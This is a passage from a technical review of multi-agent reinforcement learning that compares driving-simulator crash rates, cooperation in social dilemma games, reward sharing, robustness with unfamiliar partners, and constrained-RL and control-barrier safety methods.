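On 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of the GPUDrive cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding cars that started right beside their goals, the figures are 99.40%, 0.5% and 0.6%. A collision rate of 0.5% in nine seconds is about one crash per 30 minutes of driving, which Cornelisse and colleagues describe as well below human ability. About 9% of the scenes contained at least one failure.

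The MetaDrive results can be put on the same scale, since 30 cars driving for 200 seconds make 100 minutes of driving. In Intersection, about 16 of IPPO's cars collided per episode, or one for every six minutes of driving. With COIN, about three collided, or one for every 30 minutes.

COIN's figure matches the GPUDrive policy's, but the tasks are very different. MetaDrive sends 30 cars at a time through one junction without lights, and its wrecks remain in the way. GPUDrive's recorded scenes also contain no traffic lights, cyclists or pedestrians, but GPUDrive removes cars when they reach their goals. Its cars also observe other cars' positions and speeds directly, whereas MetaDrive's cars infer them from simplified lidar.

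In a simulation where the same policy controlled all the traffic, Gigaflow's agents drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. With other traffic, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on the nuPlan benchmark and 187 in 44,097 on Waymax. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that their policy could have avoided none of those on nuPlan and five of those on Waymax. In most of the others, the vehicles already overlapped at the start or the benchmark's own cars drove into the policy's car.

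### Does more experience close the gap?

Like IPPO's agents, Gigaflow's maximise their own rewards, and through self-play they learned to merge in turn, get through busy roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights, and clear occasional gridlocks. Zhang and colleagues write that training on individual values alone often produces selfish policies that harm the whole system, but Gigaflow's results make this common explanation for IPPO's poor scores less convincing. IPPO's weakness in MetaDrive after a million steps may be partly due to a lack of practice. Its high off-road rate in Bottleneck fits this explanation.

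But more experience does not remove every coordination problem. Cornelisse and colleagues found the highest collision rates at intersections, on fast highways and in crowded places, where one car has to let another pass or make room for it. Roundabouts, which are rare in the recordings, were also difficult. CoPO and COIN are meant to help in these same situations, although failures are now far less common.

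The amount of experience does not reliably predict the result either. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach with smaller networks and a map of Tartu in Estonia. They trained two policies for 8 to 10 days each on one GPU. The first summarised its surroundings with Deep Sets, the design MF-PPO uses, and gathered 630 years of driving. The second used a Transformer, which compares all observed objects with one another, and gathered only 57 years because it ran more slowly.

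On the main CARLA benchmark, the two had almost the same overall driving score, 30 and 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93. But the Transformer collided with other vehicles much less often than the Deep Sets policy on all three sets of CARLA routes, despite having a tenth of the experience. The Transformer's collision rates were broadly similar to Gigaflow's, and it lost most of its points for other reasons, such as running red lights and stop signs.

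Some of these failures came from the reward. The simulator drew each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. In about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the policy had learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. More training with the same reward would not correct this. They also saw a deadlock much like the one at the junction where both cars yield. A car driven by the policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both stopped and stayed there.

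Nobody has shown whether more training would erase the differences in MetaDrive. Testing this would require running IPPO, CPPO, CoPO and COIN there for much longer and comparing their scores as training continues. With 40 cars, matching the 2 billion agent steps of the GPUDrive study would take about 50 million simulator steps, 50 times what Peng and colleagues used. At the 50 steps per second they report for MetaDrive, that would take about 12 days on one simulator, or about three with the four parallel workers they used for each run. COIN's critic would mainly save training time if the other methods caught up, but if COIN stayed ahead, its design would be solving a problem that more training alone does not.

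## Which baselines cooperate when selfish behaviour pays?

Self-interested cars can learn to merge with more training, because a car that crashes usually ruins its own trip too. In a social dilemma, however, agents that get better at maximising their own rewards can leave everyone worse off. These games therefore test whether a baseline's reward, critic or learning algorithm can produce cooperation that self-interest alone would not.

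### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates or defects with a single choice. A sequential social dilemma spreads the same conflict over many steps, so cooperating means following a pattern of behaviour. SocialJax, by Guo and colleagues, contains nine such games, most adapted from an earlier collection called Melting Pot. The agents move around a grid, and each sees only an 11-by-11 window of it.

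In Clean Up, seven agents receive 1 for every apple they pick. The apples grow in an orchard, but only while a nearby river is clean enough. After the first 50 steps, there is a 50% chance at each step that another river tile becomes polluted. Agents can clean the river, but this earns them nothing and takes time they could spend picking apples. If $f$ is the polluted share of the river, apples regrow with probability

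$$P = \alpha \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\frac{f - \theta_d}{\theta_r - \theta_d},\ 0\right),\ 1\right)$$

Growth is at its maximum, $\alpha$, while pollution is at or below $\theta_r$, and falls to zero when pollution reaches $\theta_d$. (Guo and colleagues describe $\theta_d$ as the lower threshold, but the formula fits the rules of the game only if it is the higher one.)

Commons Harvest requires agents to limit their harvesting rather than do extra work. Agents again receive a reward of 1 per apple, but an apple's chance of regrowing depends on how many others remain within two squares. The chance per step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one, so the average wait rises from 40 steps to 200 and then 1,000. With none nearby, the apple never regrows, so an agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 but permanently stops the patch from regrowing.

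The game has three versions. In Open, all seven agents roam one field. In Closed, there are two rooms with one entrance each, so a single agent can guard a room by zapping intruders with a beam. In Partnership, each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents.

### Fear and greed

Let $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$ be the average rewards for cooperating and defecting when $k$ of the other agents cooperate. A game with $N$ agents is a social dilemma under the definition that Guo and colleagues use if it meets three conditions:

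1. Agents do better when all cooperate than when all defect: $R_c(N-1) > R_d(0)$.
2. A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors: $R_c(N-1) > R_c(0)$.
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating, $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$, either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both fear and greed, because defecting earns −3 rather than −5 against a defector, and 0 rather than −1 against a cooperator. The junction game is not a social dilemma in this sense. It fails the second condition because a car that yields gets 1 if the other car goes and 0 if both yield.

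Guo and colleagues classified their own games by mixing agents trained on a common reward, as cooperators, with agents trained on individual rewards, as defectors, and comparing the two groups' average rewards over 30 episodes. They found greed in Clean Up, where apples don't grow until at least three agents are cleaning, but once enough agents are cleaning, the others do better by only picking apples.

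In the Harvest games, agents had an incentive to defect out of fear that others would. In Open, a single defector strips patch after patch, so the others gain little by holding back. But if everyone else holds back, an agent does better by doing the same. This comparison covers only two trained policies, and a more skilful defector might still profit among cooperators.

### How much reward sharing is enough?

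Training on the group's reward removes the conflict between agents but makes credit assignment harder. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in their review, *Cooperation in MAL*, that these rewards leave many poor equilibria.

Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off by training IPPO with different amounts of reward exchange. The table shows average returns. The weight is how much another agent's point counts relative to an agent's own, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (common reward).

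| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

The learning algorithm is the same throughout, so the differences within a row come from the reward. In Clean Up, selfish agents still earned nothing after 300 million steps. The best result came at a weight of 0.5, where each of the seven agents keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the others.

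Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward eases credit assignment. Their counts of cleaned river tiles fit this explanation. Agents with the best exchange weight cleaned about as many tiles as agents with a common reward (107 and 110) but earned 84% more, so they probably learned to pick apples more efficiently. The best weight is uncertain because results at weights of 0.5 and 0.75 varied widely, with standard deviations of 340 and 410. But even a weight of 0.25 clearly beat the common reward.

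In Harvest: Open, by contrast, a weight of 0.25 had almost no effect, and the return kept rising up to the fully common reward. Guo and colleagues conclude that Open requires a common reward, since restraint is harder without walls to divide the field. This conclusion depends on their cut-off, the smallest weight that reaches 95% of the best return, because a weight of 0.75 reached 94%.

Guo and colleagues also say that Gift Refinement needs a common reward, which they attribute to a strong temptation to free-ride. An agent can consume a token for a reward of 1, or give it to another agent, who then gets three. Giving is better for the giver if it weights another agent's reward at more than a third of its own. A weight of 0.5 therefore already favours giving, yet the return at that weight was only 299, compared with 505 for the common reward. Part of the shortfall may be due to a failure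 to learn rather than a temptation to defect.

Of the nine games, the three with greed needed less sharing. A weight of 0.5 or less was enough to reach 95% of the best return in all three, while four of the six games with fear needed at least 0.75. With so few games, this pattern could be a coincidence.

Social value orientation, which rewards an agent for reaching a target balance between its own reward and the others', gave less consistent results. In Clean Up, the return was 51 at the prosocial angle of 45° but 1,411 at the altruistic angle of 90°, which was well above the return of IPPO with a common reward. In Harvest: Open, the altruistic agents earned only 255. They left more apples on the map than agents with a common reward did (38 against 24), because they sometimes avoided picking apples so that others could. The 45° results may understate how well that angle can perform, because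 Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of the preference at 90° and reused it at the other angles.

### Which reward did MAPPO receive?

MAPPO performed strongly in Clean Up and in Mushrooms, where some mushrooms reward everyone except the agent that eats them, but it earned less than common-reward IPPO in both Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement. The measures of cooperative behaviour that Guo and colleagues designed for each game show the same pattern.

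| Behaviour | IPPO, individual reward | IPPO, common reward | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: river tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 | 134 |
| Mushrooms: mushrooms eaten that reward only others | 4 | 20 | 23 |
| Harvest: Partnership: apples left on the map | 1.4 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Gift Refinement: tokens received | 0.03 | 28.4 | 20.2 |

Over all nine games, MAPPO had the higher score on these measures in five and common-reward IPPO in four.

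Guo and colleagues write that MAPPO's centralised value function helps to give agents an incentive for prosocial behaviour, but the incentive must have come from the reward, because a critic doesn't change the payoffs. In the published settings for Clean Up, MAPPO trained with shared rewards, so its large lead over selfish IPPO there could come from the reward, the critic or both. Comparing MAPPO with common-reward IPPO holds the reward fixed.

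Even that comparison changes more than the critic. In Clean Up, MAPPO's learning rate was twice IPPO's. IPPO also collected 256,000 steps before each update (1,000 from each of 256 copies of the game), while MAPPO collected 400 (100 from each of four copies). Guo and colleagues attribute MAPPO's less stable training to a critic that has to combine every agent's observations, but batches 640 times smaller could also make training unstable.

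A team reward did not guarantee cooperation either. VDN learns from the group's total reward, but its agents cleaned only 14 tiles in Clean Up. Guo and colleagues attribute this to VDN's summing of individual values, which is a poor fit for cleaning because one agent's work is worth little unless at least two others help.

### Cleaners and eaters

In an earlier comparison, *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) also found that sharing rewards helped most in Clean Up. They trained groups of five agents for up to a million steps, comparing IPPO and MAPPO with agents that had a social value orientation and agents that received bonuses for curiosity or for influencing others. They tuned each method separately.

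In Clean Up, the agents with a social value orientation did best, and they led by a wide margin when each agent had a different orientation angle. MAPPO came next, ahead of the curious and influence-seeking agents, and IPPO was weakest. MAPPO's agents shared one policy network while each IPPO agent had its own, so MAPPO's lead over IPPO may not come from its centralised critic.

The number of tiles a group cleaned correlated strongly with its total reward (r = 0.88), but the division of labour also mattered. In both the best group and a group of curious agents, three agents mostly cleaned and two mostly ate. The best group earned more because its members specialised further and were better at their roles. Agents that all had the same angle earned less in total than the best group, but their rewards were more equal.

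In Harvest, most methods, including IPPO, performed about equally well, but MAPPO did significantly worse. Xiang and colleagues call Harvest a "pure-motive" game because every agent benefits from keeping the apples growing. That description agrees with the finding that agents benefit from restraint when everyone else is restrained, but it doesn't account for the fear that another agent will defect.

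IPPO's good result in Harvest seems to conflict with SocialJax, where selfish agents in Harvest: Open earned less than a sixth as much as agents with a common reward. The length of training may explain the difference, because agents that are still poor at finding apples cannot exhaust the field. Xiang and colleagues also evaluated each method at its best point in training, which for IPPO could be before the agents became efficient enough to over-harvest.

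The best degree of altruism also differed between the games. In groups with varied angles, the best average angle was 75° in Clean Up and 15° in Harvest. A setting tuned on one dilemma may therefore do badly on another.

### Sixteen algorithms under a mixed reward

SocialJax compares a handful of methods on grid worlds. In Coopetition-Gym, Pant and Yu tested their 16 algorithms on abstract games modelled on business relationships. At every step, each of two to six agents chooses how much of a fixed endowment to contribute. The games fall into four classes. In the interdependence games, the agents' payoffs have fixed links, such as when a supplier relies on one buyer. In the trust games, past behaviour affects how much partners trust each other. The collective action games include public goods and team production. In the reciprocity games, agents respond to what their partners did recently.

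Private reward is the agent's own payoff $\pi_i$, and cooperative reward is the average of all payoffs. The integrated reward lies between them:

$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

The weight $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, measures how much agent $i$ depends on agent $j$. In a game modelled on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, Sony depended more on the partnership, so it puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff, while Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's.

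Pant and Yu compared the best of nine centralised methods with the best of seven independent ones under the integrated reward. Independent SAC was always the best independent learner.

| Class | Best centralised method | Leader | Lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | QMIX | Centralised | 4.8% | 2.8% to 6.7% |
| Trust | COMA | Independent | 7.7% | 2.8% to 13.1% |
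| Collective action | MASAC (SAC with a centralised critic) | Independent | 11.8% | 6.6% to 19.4% |
| Reciprocity | COMA | Centralised | 2.9% | −1.5% to 6.8% |

The interval for reciprocity includes zero, so neither kind of method is shown to do better there. For the other classes, Pant and Yu propose that centralised critics do worse when the agents' own actions change the relationship, for example by building trust or loyalty. In an earlier chapter of their report, they partly reverse this pattern, saying that centralised training does well on collective action and poorly on reciprocity.

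The size of the leads is also less certain than the intervals suggest. The paper's average returns for interdependence imply a lead of 5.9%, not 4.8%. For collective action, a second table of returns in the appendix implies a lead of 6.6%, not 11.8%. One collective-action game, based on the volunteers who develop the Apache web server, accounts for 87% of independent SAC's average score in that class because its returns are much larger than those of the other four games. Independent learners led in four of the five games, so the direction of the result does not depend on Apache alone.

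### When the reward changes the leader

Pant and Yu repeated the comparison under all three rewards. In a game based on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner led by 8.1% under private reward. The best centralised method led by 1.7% under integrated reward and by 3.5% under cooperative reward. The leader changed between private and integrated reward in 11 of the 20 games. In nine of those 11, as in the App Store game, an independent learner led under private reward and a centralised method led under integrated reward.

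The paper's written summary of this finding states the opposite, that centralised methods lead under private reward. The summary is probably wrong, because the paper's table, figure and more detailed discussion all contradict it.

Pant and Yu attribute the change to the partners' payoffs in the integrated reward. This is plausible, because a critic that receives all the agents' observations has more information for predicting those payoffs. But they picked the best method of each kind separately under each reward, so the algorithms compared may differ between rewards. The change in which kind ranks first therefore doesn't show that the critic is responsible. It does show that rankings depend on the reward, so a ranking under one reward is a poor guide to performance under another.

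### Comparing algorithms that differ mainly in the critic

COMA and QMIX differ from independent SAC in much more than the critic's input. For example, QMIX has no separate policy network, and COMA lacks SAC's bonus for randomness. IPPO and MAPPO are a closer pair, as are independent SAC and MASAC. Pant and Yu list the returns of all four under the integrated reward, along with those of a mean-field actor-critic and two simple strategies, including tit for tat, which copies the partner's previous level of cooperation.

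| Method | Interdependence | Collective action | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 13,489 | 38,490 | 31,450 |
| MAPPO | 37,480 | 89,460 | 62,120 |
| Independent SAC | 65,364 | 1,272,300 | 122,285 |
| MASAC | 39,733 | 1,193,689 | 85,620 |
| Mean-field actor-critic | 69,623 | 608,291 | 113,201 |
| Random choices | 17,595 | 56,780 | 42,680 |
| Tit for tat | 33,066 | 610,835 | 110,098 |

The centralised critic did better in the PPO pair and worse in the SAC pair. MAPPO earned two to three times as much as IPPO in all three classes, including collective action, where the headline comparison favoured independent learning. Independent SAC beat MASAC in all three, including interdependence, where the headline comparison favoured centralised training. It also won on the trust games, by 65,496 to 54,771. Within each pair, the same algorithm won in every class, whereas the winner should change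 between classes if the type of game decided whether a centralised critic helps.

IPPO's results are too poor to support a conclusion about critics. It scored below random choices in all three classes, so it had not learned the games. MAPPO did little better on the trust games, scoring 28,990 against 32,418 for random choices. Pant and Yu used default settings for every game. They ran IPPO and independent SAC with a standard software library but MAPPO and MASAC with their own code, so differences in implementation could account for part of the gap between IPPO and MAPPO, and between independent SAC and MASAC.

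The larger difference is between PPO and SAC. For the collective action games, Pant and Yu calculated reference scores of 78,840 for free-riding and about 1.3 million for the best fixed level of cooperation. MAPPO ended just above the free-riding score and IPPO below it, while independent SAC came within 2% of the cooperative score. All three trained on the same integrated reward, so a reward that makes cooperation worthwhile was not enough by itself. The agents also needed an algorithm that could learn to cooperate in these games.

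On another measure, too, MAPPO is closer to IPPO than to the other centralised methods. Pant and Yu estimated what share of each algorithm's return depended on including the partners' payoffs in the reward. For 12 algorithms, both independent and centralised, the typical share was between 34% and 58%. It was below 20% for MAPPO, IPPO, a self-play version of PPO and independent A2C, an older relative of PPO. They conclude that these four algorithms learned policies that barely responded to the partners' payoffs.

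The mean-field actor-critic scores well in the table, but its interdependence score covers only the two interdependence games with more than two agents. Pant and Yu do not run it on two-agent games, where there is nothing to average. Its reciprocity score is harder to interpret, because they report it as covering all five games, although two of them have only two agents. The methods' scores can be compared directly in the collective action games, which all have at least four agents. In these games, the mean-field method earned far more than MAPPO, about the same as tit for tat, and less than half as much as independent SAC.

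## Do the learned policies stay safe with unfamiliar partners, and do constraints help?

The returns in these games, like most of the crash rates in MetaDrive, come from agents that trained together. A car on a public road also meets drivers that learned elsewhere. Suppose one group of cars has learned to give way to the right at the junction, and another group to give way to the left. When two cars from the same group meet, exactly one goes and they never crash. When cars from different groups meet, either both yield or both go, depending on which side each is on. If the two cases are equally likely, the cars crash in half of these meetings and average a return of −5 each. Testing within either group would never reveal this problem.

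### More or fewer cars than in training

Peng and colleagues ran their trained policies with 10 to 50 cars in Roundabout and 10 to 30 in Intersection. In both, IPPO and MFPO succeeded less often in sparse traffic than in dense traffic, even though emptier roads ought to be easier. CoPO did not have this problem. In Parking Lot, all the methods seemed to overfit to the number of cars they had trained with.

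They attribute this to overfitting to the other agents' policies. But the same policy still drove every car in this test, so the partners were familiar and only the situation was new. The cars had trained in queues, so the policy may simply have had little experience of driving fast on an open road.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 6 to 36 cars in Intersection and 8 to 48 in Roundabout. In Intersection, COIN's success rate stayed above 90% with fewer than 24 cars and fell to 84% with 36. CoPO's was around 75%, and CPPO did worst. In Roundabout, independent TD3 was stable until it dropped sharply at 32 cars, and the other baselines followed a similar trend. The 2021 study found roughly the reverse for IPPO and MFPO, which were weak in sparse traffic, so that weakness may have come from the earlier set-up rather than from the algorithms.

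### Cars that follow rules

In an appendix, Peng and colleagues run a more direct test by replacing some of the partners with a simple rule-based driver that cruises, changes lanes and makes emergency stops. This driver controls 25%, 50% or 75% of the cars. The table gives success rates (%).

| Method | Rule-based cars | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking Lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
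| IPPO | None | 70.81 | 60.47 | 82.90 | 72.43 | 61.05 |
| IPPO | 25% | 55.17 | 58.64 | 43.60 | 65.96 | 56.09 |
| IPPO | 75% | 50.49 | 54.35 | 40.19 | 64.86 | 49.69 |
| CoPO | None | 73.67 | 78.97 | 86.13 | 79.68 | 65.04 |
| CoPO | 25% | 71.55 | 78.40 | 85.72 | 74.99 | 62.60 |
| CoPO | 75% | 71.29 | 82.05 | 84.65 | 69.98 | 38.51 |

IPPO got worse in every environment, and in Tollgate its success rate almost halved when only a quarter of the cars were unfamiliar. CoPO mostly maintained its performance, except in Parking Lot, where it ended below IPPO. Peng and colleagues attribute CoPO's robustness to the random angles its cars draw during training, but they did not test CoPO with a single fixed angle. The draws also did not give the cars more varied partners, because the cars share one policy that does not receive the angle.

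It is unclear whether these rates include the rule-based cars. If they do, only a quarter of the cars in Tollgate differ between the two methods when 75% are replaced, yet the gap is 44 points. IPPO's cars would have to be causing many of the rule-based cars to fail too. The results are also noisy, since CoPO's rate in Roundabout dips to 63% when half the cars are replaced and recovers when three quarters are. The test did not include MFPO, and it used only one kind of unfamiliar partner, the rule-based car, which probably behaves more predictably than a human driver.

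### Melting Pot

Melting Pot applies the same idea to social dilemmas and other games. Researchers train a population on a game, called a substrate, and then place some of its members among agents they have never met. Each combination of a substrate and a set of unfamiliar agents is a scenario. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios and used reinforcement learning to reduce the work of creating them.

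In one type of game, eight identical-looking players collect resources of three colours and earn little if they choose different colours. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) explains that agreeing on a colour is difficult when newcomers don't know the existing convention.

Melting Pot was also used for a contest, whose submissions are analysed in *Beyond the high score* (2025). According to that analysis, each entry's score was the average return of its own agents, which the organisers scaled so that 0 matched the worst baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) and 1 the best. An entry could score well by exploiting generous strangers, because their returns did not count. The analysis tries to address this by estimating each entry's abilities from its scores and the cooperative demands of each scenario.

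A scaled score also depends on how good the baselines were. In the cooking games, the *Melting Pot 2.0* baselines trained without the extra rewards that most earlier work had used to guide learning, and they scored very low. Beating them in these games would be weak evidence of skill with unfamiliar partners.

Some comparisons use Melting Pot's games but omit its test scenarios, which pair agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports that two methods based on learned models of the environment clearly outperformed IPPO on four of the games. But it excluded the test scenarios and gave each agent the sum of all agents' rewards, so the result concerns cooperation among agents trained together.

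*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Its agents predict what a partner is trying to do, and they outperformed the other methods compared in a cooking game with 12 partners that had different preferences. However, all the players want the same meals, so the test leaves out the conflicts of interest that make strangers risky in traffic.

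### A penalty and a limit

One way to handle unfamiliar situations is to make safety a requirement rather than one part of the reward. With only a crash penalty, the agent will still risk a crash whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, and nobody knows beforehand what crash rate a given penalty will produce.

In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) found that raising the safety penalties in Bottleneck had unpredictable effects. IPPO's success rate rose from 9% to 58% when they multiplied the penalties by 5, but was only 18% when they multiplied them by 10. MFPO's rose from 48% to 62%, then fell to 42%, while CoPO's fell steadily from 75% to 66%.

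A constraint specifies the acceptable amount of harm instead. The environment reports a cost $c_t$ separately from the reward, for instance 1 for each crash, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. The usual way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, write as

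$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ (again unrelated to the earlier ones) is a penalty that adjusts itself. After each batch, with step size $\eta$ and measured cost $\hat{J}_C$, it becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\right)$$

The cost weight $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. PPO needs only a second critic to predict costs, and then uses the advantage $A^R - \lambda A^C$, the reward advantage minus the weighted cost advantage.

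At the junction, two cars with a shared policy and identical observations crash in 4.6% of meetings. Suppose the limit is 1% and $\eta$ is 100. The first update raises $\lambda$ from 0 to about 3.6, which increases each car's penalty for a crash from 10 to 13.6. Once the cars have adapted, they crash in 2.9% of meetings, and the next update raises $\lambda$ to 5.5. $\lambda$ settles at 16, where each car goes 10% of the time and the crash rate is exactly 1%.

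The constraint keeps crashes to 1% in training, but both cars yield in 81% of meetings. Like reward mixing, it doesn't give them a convention for who goes first. The 1% crash rate also doesn't hold with unfamiliar partners. When one of these cars meets a car that always goes, they crash 10% of the time, because the limit applied to an average over the training partners.

In practice, the multiplier $\lambda$ may not settle. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that Lagrangian methods are prone to oscillation and violations. The multiplier can keep growing until the policy is too cautious, then shrink until the violations return. Their alternative gives the agent a small bonus within the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty beyond it. They tested a multi-agent version against MAPPO in MetaDrive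 but report only the cars' collective reward, which was similar, so it is unknown whether the method reduced crashes there.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard constrained baselines for several agents. Each agent has its own costs and limits, but all agents share one reward. Gu and colleagues point out that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together, such as when two cars enter an unprotected junction unaware of each other.

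MAPPO-Lagrangian is MAPPO with the self-adjusting penalty. MACPO instead builds the limits into each update. The agents update one at a time, taking account of the policies already updated. Each agent looks for the best improvement that keeps its own estimated costs within their limits. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) explains that if no such update exists, the agent takes a step that only reduces cost.

This works in theory because an agent's cost cannot rise much if all the policies change slowly. For agent $i$ and one of its costs, Gu and colleagues prove that

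$$J_C^i(\bar{\pi}) \le J_C^i(\pi) + L_C^i(\bar{\pi}^i) + \nu\sum_{h=1}^{n} D(\pi^h, \bar{\pi}^h)$$

Here $\pi$ and $\bar{\pi}$ are the old and new joint policies, and $L_C^i$ is the change in cost that agent $i$ can estimate from its own new policy. $D$ measures how much each agent's policy has changed in the state where it changed most. They use this to prove that the exact version of MACPO never lowers the team's return and meets every limit at every iteration, if it starts from a policy that meets them.

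The guarantee is hard to use directly. The factor $\nu$ is $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600, so only minute updates are certain to be safe. The practical algorithm uses larger steps and estimates everything from samples. *SafeDiSTL* notes that the algorithm therefore does not guarantee that every run of the policy satisfies the constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MAPPO-Lagrangian as easier to implement and usually faster, but says it also lacks a hard guarantee.

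Comparing MAPPO-Lagrangian with ordinary MAPPO on the same team reward isolates the effect of the constraint, whereas comparing it with IPPO on individual rewards would also change the reward and the critic. Cars with separate destinations could not use the shared reward, so the proof that the return never falls, which depends on that reward, would no longer apply.

### Warning the others

Patel and Truong argue that many safety failures come from poor coordination, and that a penalty corrects this only after harm has occurred. Their method, Co2PO, adds communication to the Lagrangian approach. Each agent predicts from its own observation whether it will soon incur a cost. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the agent posts to a shared board its state, its intention and a signal about yielding. The other agents use the most relevant posts when choosing their actions.

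They compared it with two unconstrained methods, MAPPO and HAPPO (which updates agents in sequence), and with both constrained baselines. The table gives averages over tasks in which simulated robots must reach target speeds without incurring safety costs, with three seeds per method. The feasible return is the highest return among checkpoints that met the cost limit.

| Method | Feasible return | Highest cost in training | Final cost |
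|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 866 | 855 | 525.34 |
| HAPPO | 1,023 | 792 | 536.05 |
| MACPO | 738 | 79 | 6.94 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 2 | 1.54 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 231 | 12.30 |

Constraints helped here. MAPPO-Lagrangian cut MAPPO's final cost by more than 99% and found better policies within the cost limit. Co2PO earned 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its final cost was eight times as high and its peak cost over a hundred times as high. Patel and Truong regard the early violations as useful exploration and the final costs as acceptable. That may be reasonable in a simulator, but not for robots that learn in the real world.

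The evidence from their navigation tasks is harder to use. They write that no method met the cost limit in any of these tasks, but they also list feasible returns, which would require at least one method to have met it. In that list, HAPPO scores 13 and Co2PO scores 10, which contradicts their claim that Co2PO was best across all settings.

Co2PO's agents also need the board after training, whereas the other methods act on local observations alone. An unfamiliar partner that never posts to the board would not appear on it.

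### Filtering each action

All these constraints limit an average. If the limit is 0.05 crashes per episode, a policy may meet it with one crash in every 20 episodes or with a five-car pile-up in every 100. A control barrier function is meant to rule out violations at every moment. It is a function $b(s)$ that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. If the state changes according to $\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)a$, the controller allows only actions $a$ for which

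$$\nabla b(s) \cdot \left(f(s) + g(s)a\right) + \alpha(b(s)) \ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The state may approach the edge of the safe region, but the maximum rate at which $b$ can decrease shrinks as it does so, reaching zero at the edge.

Suppose a car controls its speed $v$ directly and must stay at least 2 metres from a stopped car $x$ metres ahead. Then $b = x - 2$, which falls at the rate $v$. With $\alpha(b) = 0.5b$, the condition becomes $v \le 0.5(x-2)$. If the learned policy chooses 8 metres per second, the filter leaves that speed unchanged at a distance of 22 metres, where the limit is 10. At 12 metres it cuts the speed to 5, and at 4 metres to 1. A car that controls its acceleration needs a second condition of the same kind, because acceleration affects the distance only through the speed.

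Ahmad and colleagues combined such filters with learning on two levels. The upper level, trained with MAPPO or QMIX on the total reward of all the cars, chooses one of five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, or changing lanes to the left or right. The lower level carries out the skill by solving, at each step, a small optimisation problem whose barrier conditions cover nearby cars, road edges and toll booths. Learning adjusts the settings of this problem but cannot remove the conditions.

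They trained the method in MetaDrive with five seeds, replacing Parking Lot with a motorway merge. The table gives success rates (%) for the version that uses MAPPO. The last column shows results for the same system with skills chosen at random.

| Environment | IPPO | MFPO | CoPO | Barrier method | Random skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 43 | 43 | 48 | 99 | 94 |
| Intersection | 72 | 59 | 73 | 97 | 86 |
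| Roundabout | 85 | 85 | 80 | 99 | 68 |
| Bottleneck | 9 | 48 | 75 | 99 | 65 |
| Tollgate | 8 | 11 | 0 | 99 | 91 |

The baselines' scores are doubtful, because IPPO and CoPO both did well in Tollgate in the 2021 study, also with 40 cars. Their failures here probably reflect the set-up rather than the algorithms. The barrier method's results are still impressive, since they are also higher than COIN's on the three roads that both studies used, though the number of cars differed on two of them.

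Much of that success came from knowledge the designers supplied. The filter uses a mathematical model of how a car steers, along with the positions and speeds of its neighbours, and the designers wrote the five skills by hand. Cars that chose skills at random still did better in Intersection than cars trained with IPPO or CoPO. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the barrier-based controller with a conventional one, the success rate was 14% in Intersection and 0% elsewhere. A comparison with IPPO therefore varies the reward, critic, available actions and prior knowledge at once.

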